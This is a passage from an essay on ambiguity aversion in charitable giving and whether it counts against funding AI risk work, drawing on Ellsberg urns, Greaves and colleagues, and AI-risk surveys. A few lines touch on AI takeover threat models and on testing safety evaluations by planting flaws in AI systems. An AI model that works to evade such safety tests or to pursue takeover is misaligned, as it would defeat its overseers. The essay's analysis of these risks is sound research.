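As with the two urns, no single probability of drawing black fits both preferences. The first implies a probability below one third, and the second implies one above it.

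The pair of preferences also violates the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made a foundation of expected utility theory. Under this principle, if two options give the same result in some event, that event should make no difference to which one you prefer. Bets 1 and 2 both pay nothing if the ball is yellow, and bets 3 and 4 both pay $100. If the ball isn't yellow, bet 3 pays the same as bet 1, and bet 4 pays the same as bet 2. So anyone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 should prefer bet 3 to bet 4.

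A defender of ambiguity aversion can reply that the yellow prize matters. Adding it to a bet on black means you win on any of the 60 black or yellow balls, so you no longer need to know how many there are of each. Adding it to a bet on red makes the known odds unknown. The sure-thing principle treats each event separately, but ambiguity depends on how the events combine. The two sides dispute whether that is a good reason to break the principle, so the example does not settle much by itself. The example becomes more troubling when the choice takes place in stages.

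### Paying to avoid free information

Suppose you can choose between bets 3 and 4 now, or first find out for free whether the ball is yellow. If it is yellow, you win $100 either way. If it isn't, you then choose whether to bet on red or black.

A bettor with α = 0.25 initially plans to choose black, because that plan amounts to bet 4 and is worth $66.67. Then she learns that the ball is not yellow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the standard way to update a set of probabilities: update each one separately on the new evidence. The chance of red now lies between one third and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and two thirds. Red is worth $50 to her and black only $16.67, so she chooses red instead.

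If she foresees this, she knows that listening will effectively leave her with bet 3, which is worth $50 to her at the start. She would rather have bet 4, so she would pay up to $16.67 not to hear the news. Looking ahead solved the problem with Elga's bets, but here it makes her pay. The statistician I. J. Good showed that someone with precise probabilities who maximises expected value never has a reason to pay to avoid free evidence.

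This is a problem for defending ambiguity aversion on the grounds that it encourages research. It often does, and Pat had good reason to watch more flips of her coin. But here the new information rules out part of a bet whose overall odds were known, and the odds of the remaining part are unknown. Something similar could happen with a drug that works against two strains of a disease. Suppose the strains together cause two thirds of cases, but nobody knows how many each causes. If a test rules out one strain, the doctor no longer knows the drug's chance of working.

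The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made aversion to information central to their critique, *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). The bettor could avoid this aversion by sticking to black after learning that the ball isn't yellow, but then her choice would depend on a prize she can no longer win. They consider this irrational too, and compare it to letting sunk costs affect a decision.

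Another explanation for Ellsberg's choices is that people bring a sensible habit of caution to an experiment where it has no use. In ordinary life, someone who offers you a bet with unknown odds may know more than you do or may have rigged it. The habit could still be useful to a donor, because a charity usually knows more about its weaknesses than the people it asks for money. But this is a reason to expect worse odds, and a donor can allow for it by lowering their estimate of those odds.

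In a reply published the same year, *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, the economist Marciano Siniscalchi argued that the behaviour they find absurd reflects trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The bettor knows that her later self will rank the options differently, so she avoids the news to protect the plan she now prefers, much as people keep sweets out of the house. This makes her behaviour understandable, but she still gives up information to keep to her plan, which a person with precise probabilities would not have to do. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler regard rationality as a compromise between coherence and having good reasons for one's beliefs, and on that view the sacrifice may be worthwhile. The stronger claim that every rational person must be averse to ambiguity is harder to defend.

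### Whose attitude should govern?

Even if it is permissible to be averse to ambiguity with your own money, it may not be when the money is meant to help other people. Buchak sets out three possibilities. Donors could follow their own attitude, adopt the attitude of the people they want to help, or follow a single attitude that is correct for everyone making such choices. She doesn't choose among them, but thinks many answers will lead donors to be averse to risk, ambiguity or both, since many people are.

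Adopting the beneficiaries' attitudes to ambiguity might justify only a small penalty for projects with unknown probabilities. The subjects in the experiment that Dembo and colleagues reanalysed were only mildly ambiguity-averse on average, and their attitudes varied a good deal. Donors would also have to decide how to combine the attitudes of people who disagree, or who benefit from different projects.

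Rowe and Voorhoeve (2018), in *Egalitarianism under Severe Uncertainty*, assume that aversion to ambiguity is rationally permissible, but don't claim that everyone must have it. They consider decisions such as whether the British government should have spent £1.2 billion in 2009 to prepare for a new strain of influenza. As Jabarian (2020) explains their view in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, facing unknown chances burdens a person and makes their prospects worse. Suppose Ann will go blind without treatment. One treatment has a 50% chance of curing her, while a new one will either cure her or do nothing, with no information about the odds. Rowe and Voorhoeve would count the unknown odds as a moral drawback of the new treatment.

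This burden falls on individuals, so it can exist even when the total benefit is certain. Suppose a treatment will cure one of two patients, Ann or Bea, but nobody knows the odds that it will be Ann. Each faces an unknown chance of recovery, although exactly one will recover. Rowe and Voorhoeve prefer a treatment that gives each a known 50% chance. A donor who cares only about the number of people cured has no reason to share that preference.

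Jabarian objects with a case where unknown odds are better. One urn has equal numbers of black and red balls, and another has an unknown mix. You choose an urn, draw a ball, put it back, draw again, and win if the colours match. The first urn gives you a 50% chance of winning. If the share of red balls in the second urn is p, your chance with that urn is p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% if the colours are equal and higher otherwise. If you always avoided unknown odds, you would choose the worse urn.

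That is a good objection to treating unknown chances as bad in themselves, but α-maximin avoids the initial mistake. At α = 0.25, it values two draws from the unknown urn as a 62.5% chance of winning. The problem arises when you can switch urns after the first draw. If the first ball is red, the chance of another red from the same urn could be almost anything, so its α-maximin value is about 26%, and you would switch to the known urn for a 50% chance. As with the three-colour urn, you abandon the plan that looked best at the start.

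Jabarian also objects that if Ann knows the odds are uncertain and wants to take the chance, a planner who refuses on her behalf imposes the planner's own caution on her. Jabarian thinks planners should normally use the citizens' attitudes unless they have better information. This is hard to apply to existential risk, because most of the people who stand to benefit have not been born, so nobody can ask them. Donors have to guess at future people's attitudes from those of people alive now, rely on their own, or find an argument that one attitude is correct for everyone.

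## Whether the aversion counts against AI risk work

Suppose it is permissible to dislike unknown probabilities when giving. The argument for marking down AI risk work then has two premises:

1. The effects of AI risk work are more ambiguous than the effects of proven health programmes.
2. Ambiguity about the effects of your own action is a reason against taking it.

If both premises are true, an ambiguity-averse donor should discount AI risk work more than malaria nets. But a donor might instead dislike ambiguity about how well the world will go. That donor can reject the premise about one's own action, because a gift can reduce ambiguity about the world even when the gift's own effect is ambiguous.

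### Your own effect and the state of the world

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues call the two attitudes difference-making and axiological (or "world-regarding") ambiguity aversion in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022 working paper, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024). In one of their examples, Catalina can improve her country after an election if she has befriended the winning party, but nobody knows the odds of either party winning. If she dislikes ambiguity about her own contribution, she befriends both parties so that she can do the same amount of good whoever wins. If she dislikes ambiguity about how the country will fare, she puts all her effort into befriending the party that would govern worse, so that if it wins, her help makes up for some of the damage.

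Extinction risk has a similar structure. The risk is already very ambiguous before anyone donates, and Greaves and colleagues see no particular reason to think that work to reduce it adds to the ambiguity.

A hypothetical example shows how much the two attitudes can differ. A catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and its probability is either 0.1 or 0.3. One project cuts that probability by a tenth, to 0.09 or 0.27, for an expected gain of 1 or 3 units. A sure programme gains 2 units either way. The project in the last row of the table might backfire, since it either raises the probability by a tenth or cuts it by three tenths.

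| Option | Possible gains | Smallest gain | Possible values of the world | Worst case for the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | −10 or −30 | −30 |
| Risk project | 1 or 3 | 1 | −9 or −27 | −27 |
| Sure programme | 2 | 2 | −8 or −28 | −28 |
| Risk project that might backfire | −3 to 9 | −3 | −7 to −33 | −33 |

A donor with α at zero considers only the worst case. If she cares about her own effect, she picks the sure programme, because its worst-case effect is 2 and the risk project's is 1. If she cares about the world, she picks the risk project, because the worst outcome is then −27 rather than −28. The risk project works as a hedge because it does the most good when the danger is greatest. At any α below 0.5, aversion to ambiguity about one's own effect still favours the sure programme, and aversion to ambiguity about the world still favours the risk project.

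The penalty returns when the project might backfire. Its worst case is −33, which is worse than doing nothing, and a donor who cares about the world rejects it at any α below 0.5. A donor who cares about her own effect rejects it only if α is below 0.25, because she counts the full 9 units that it might gain in the dangerous world. For the first donor, those 9 units only turn a −30 into a −21, which is neither the best case nor the worst, so they don't affect her decision.

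This assumes that nobody can estimate the odds of a backfire. If harm and benefit are equally likely, the project cuts the probability by a tenth on average. The worst case is −27 again, and the donor who cares about the world prefers the project to the sure programme. So Duffy's negative scores for risky projects may not apply to her, because they depend on stated odds of backfire.

### When cautious donors do worse together

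Greaves and colleagues argue that a benevolent donor who cares about ambiguity in her own effect can defeat the purpose of giving. In their example, Bussaba and Rochana each bet on one of Ellsberg's two urns. One urn has equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other has an unknown mix. A single ball drawn from each urn settles all bets on that urn. Bussaba wins if the ball is black, and Rochana wins if it is red. A winning bet on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a winning bet on the unknown urn does as much good as saving 10 + x lives.

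If both women choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins. Together they are certain to save 10 lives if both choose the known urn, and to do the equivalent of saving 10 + x if both choose the unknown one. But if each is averse enough to ambiguity about the lives she herself saves, both choose the known urn.

They don't have to be very averse. Suppose x is 0.5 and each woman thinks her chance of winning with the unknown urn is between 0.4 and 0.6. To each of them the known urn is worth 5 lives, and the unknown urn is worth between 4.2 and 6.3. She prefers the known urn whenever α is below 0.38. (Greaves and colleagues put α on the worst case, so their threshold is 0.62.)

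Two donors who cared about the total could also both choose the known urn, if each expected the other to choose it. They could solve this by talking, because each would want to switch if the other did. Talking wouldn't help Bussaba and Rochana, because each prefers the known urn whatever the other does.

AI donors could be in the same position. Suppose one donor can fund preparations that pay off only if AI progress is fast, and another can fund preparations that pay off only if it is slow. Neither knows the odds that hers will pay off, so both give to something surer but less valuable, even though one of the two preparations was certain to pay off.

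Greaves and colleagues also raise an objection to difference-making risk aversion that doesn't carry over to ambiguity aversion. Suppose that if you do nothing, the world will be worth 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 either way. Option B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails. A leaves the world worth either 10 or 20, and B leaves it worth either 10 or slightly more than 20, with equal chances in each case. B is therefore at least as likely as A to reach any given level, and more likely to exceed 20. This means B stochastically dominates A, and anyone who cares only about how good the world is should prefer it. A donor who is averse to risk in her own contribution can still choose A, because it is certain to make a difference.

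They find no such violation for ambiguity aversion. If one option dominates another under every probability in an α-maximin donor's set, its highest and lowest expected values are both higher than the other's, so she prefers it.

This leaves collective defeat as their main objection. They conclude from it that these preferences aren't purely benevolent, but not that they are immoral. They suggest that the real motive may be a wish for a more meaningful life.

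### Can a donor reasonably care about her own effect?

Clatterbuck denies that this concern has to be about oneself. Her example is Jane, a major donor who moves millions of dollars from fighting child malnutrition to helping farmed insects, which she thinks have only a 1% chance of being sentient. Other people can object that the money will almost certainly do nothing, even though it isn't their money. On this view, it matters how many possible futures a gift improves, as well as how much it improves them.

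Clatterbuck defends aversion to inefficacy, but an ambiguity-averse donor could borrow the argument. It works better against the charge of self-regard than against the urn example. A stranger who chose for both women but judged each bet separately would make the same mistake without any wish to be a hero, and could avoid it only by judging the bets together. Greaves and colleagues similarly argue that people who are averse to risk in what they achieve *together* don't defeat themselves in this way. But there is no obvious reason to limit the group to two people, and once it includes everyone, caring about the difference the group makes is hard to distinguish from caring about the world.

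One could also defend the attitude as a practical rule, since donors usually know more about what their gifts will change than about how good the world will be. This rule may be sensible for someone funding malaria nets, but it is less useful for AI risk work, where the effect of a gift is also unknown.

St. Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, has some sympathy for difference-making but objects to measuring every option against a fixed default, usually doing nothing. Someone who judges acts by their consequences has no reason to give inaction this special role. The default can also be whatever the donor already does. In the illustration, a new donor who cares about her own effect picks the sure programme at any α below 0.5. A donor with the same attitude who already gives to the risk project every month, and treats that as her default, would stay with it, because switching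 would gain 1 unit if the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 and lose 1 unit if it is 0.3.

One remedy that St. Jules suggests for risk aversion is to measure the difference both ways. You value the project compared with doing nothing, value doing nothing compared with the project, and subtract. Applied to α-maximin, this has a drastic result. If the project's gain lies between L and H, its value becomes

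[αH + (1 − α)L] − [α(−L) + (1 − α)(−H)] = H + L

The result no longer depends on α, so the donor now judges the project by the middle of its range, just as someone with no ambiguity aversion would. In this case, at least, the penalty came entirely from treating inaction as special.

A different remedy preserves some caution by giving both large gains and large losses less than proportional weight. St. Jules expects this to favour near-term causes over long-shot ones. It could count against AI risk work, but the reason would be that the work combines huge stakes with small chances, and this reason would apply even if everyone knew the odds.

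### Are health programmes any less ambiguous?

Trials can measure how many children malaria nets save, but not how those children and their descendants will change the population, the economy and politics over the following centuries. Philosophers call our ignorance of such effects cluelessness. Greaves has argued that these effects are enormously ambiguous, and Greaves and colleagues add that they are at least as ambiguous for near-term programmes as for work on extinction risk, and plausibly more so.

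If an averse donor counts these effects, malaria nets look very bad. Suppose nets gain 2 units now and their later effects are worth anything from −50 to 50. At α = 0.25, nets are worth −23 to a donor who cares about the difference she makes, so she shouldn't buy them. She would have to reject most other gifts for the same reason. St. Jules raises this worry about difference-making risk aversion, which can favour inaction because almost every act might have large unintended effects.

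A defender of the premise can reply that we should leave out distant effects when we have no more reason to expect good than harm from them. Nets then keep the 2 units that the trials support. This reply is reasonable, but the donor has to apply it to AI risk work too. If she ignores the far future there, the work still has the value of protecting people alive now, who would die in a catastrophe. If she counts the far future for AI because she thinks survival is good, the work has a benefit that nets lack, provided it makes survival more likely.

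Health programmes are less ambiguous than AI risk work if we consider only the next few decades. This is much harder to show over longer periods, and the comparison then depends on what exactly is unknown about AI risk work.

### Three unknowns about AI

Researchers disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk 2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models' agreement is not a good reason for a donor to adopt this narrower range, because their answers are not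 independent, and Kauk thinks they plausibly reflect an average of what people have written.

Estimates also depend on how fast AI develops. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June of that year on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

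Ambiguity about the size of the risk weakens the case for AI risk work only slightly. A project that cuts the risk by a fixed fraction does no good if the risk is zero and a great deal if it is 70%. An ambiguity-averse donor who cares about her own effect values the project at less than its average benefit, but never below zero. If she cares instead about how the world turns out, she has extra reason to fund it, because it helps most when the risk is highest.

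*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that many kinds of safety research depend on someone being able to stop or slow AI development. A test that reveals a dangerous ability achieves little if the developer releases the system anyway. It is uncertain whether anyone will be able to intervene. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The models were already public, so the suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release, but it does show that a government was willing to intervene.

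If the only doubt is whether anyone will act on the research, the worst case is that the money achieves nothing. The penalty is then limited, as it was for Buchak's insurance.

The most damaging unknown is whether the work reduces the danger or increases it. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2025) argues that some safety work may increase it. Company leaders and policymakers can understand some safety problems, which Dai calls legible, and are unlikely to allow a system's release while those remain unsolved. Other problems are obscure, and leaders may go ahead without noticing them. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. On this argument, the same project can turn from helpful to harmful as the problem it addresses becomes better known.

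Readers of the post disputed this. One doubted that leaders would wait at all, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release systems regardless, solving the visible problems doesn't make them do so sooner. Another reader thought the harm was real but came from popular techniques, such as training models on human ratings, which often make the obscure problems worse. Dai also discusses the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's counterargument that work on today's models can build the knowledge needed for harder problems later.

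Much of this depends on whether developers in fact hold systems back while known problems remain. Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which some of the institute's forecasters cited, suggests that they sometimes do. That gives Dai's argument some support, though we can't infer from a single case how often solving a problem shortens the delay.

Alignment work could also backfire through misuse. The better people can control an AI system's behaviour, the more useful it may be to someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques may carry this risk, but doesn't present this as sufficient reason to give up on alignment. It proposes looking for methods that make an AI takeover less likely without giving users such fine control. An ambiguity-averse donor has reason to prefer those methods, since they remove one way her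 gift could do harm.

### Paying to find out

Research can probably do least to reduce ambiguity about the chance of catastrophe, since there is no record of past cases to estimate it from. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 exercise in which 22 forecasters and experts worked together on their disagreement. The concerned group put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Some of the ambiguity will shrink without research, because by 2030 people will know whether AI progress was slow or rapid.

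The size of an effect is easier to study. Researchers could plant flaws in AI systems, count how many a safety test finds, and follow what developers do with the results. A test that finds most of the flaws but never delays a release has a small effect.

Evidence about whether the work does good or harm would be the most useful to an ambiguity-averse donor. If Dai is right, companies should tend to release systems sooner once a well-known safety problem is solved, and a study of past releases could look for that pattern. It would also help to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up the development of new capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, so capabilities could advance faster than safeguards and leave the world worse off. A donor funding AI tools for safety researchers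 would want to know whether those tools help capability researchers more.

Such a study could reveal whether the project discussed earlier would raise the risk by a tenth or cut it by three tenths. A donor could then fund the project if it helps, gaining 3 to 9 units, and the sure programme if it doesn't, gaining 2. If she has no idea what the study will show, this plan's expected gain lies between 2 and 9. The table shows what she would pay for the study if she cares about her own effect.

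| α | Best option without the study | Value of that option | Value with the study | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Project | 3 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | Sure programme | 2 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | Sure programme | 2 | 3.75 | 1.75 |
| 0 | Sure programme | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A mildly averse donor values the study more than a neutral donor does, because without it she would give up on the project. The study is worthless to a donor so averse that she considers only the worst case, because she assumes it will bring bad news.

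A donor who cares about the world would pay much less, 0.4 units at α = 0.4. The study leaves her worst case at −28 and improves her best case only from −8 to −7, and α-maximin gives no weight to anything in between.

Clatterbuck makes a similar recommendation about shrimp and insects, whose sentience is also uncertain. An ambiguity-averse donor can help animals that are more likely to be sentient, or fund research into the poorly understood ones. For AI, such research is a form of AI risk work. It can backfire too, for example if a published test shows developers how to make their systems more capable. A donor can reduce that danger by choosing studies that would be of little use to AI developers, such as a history of past release decisions.
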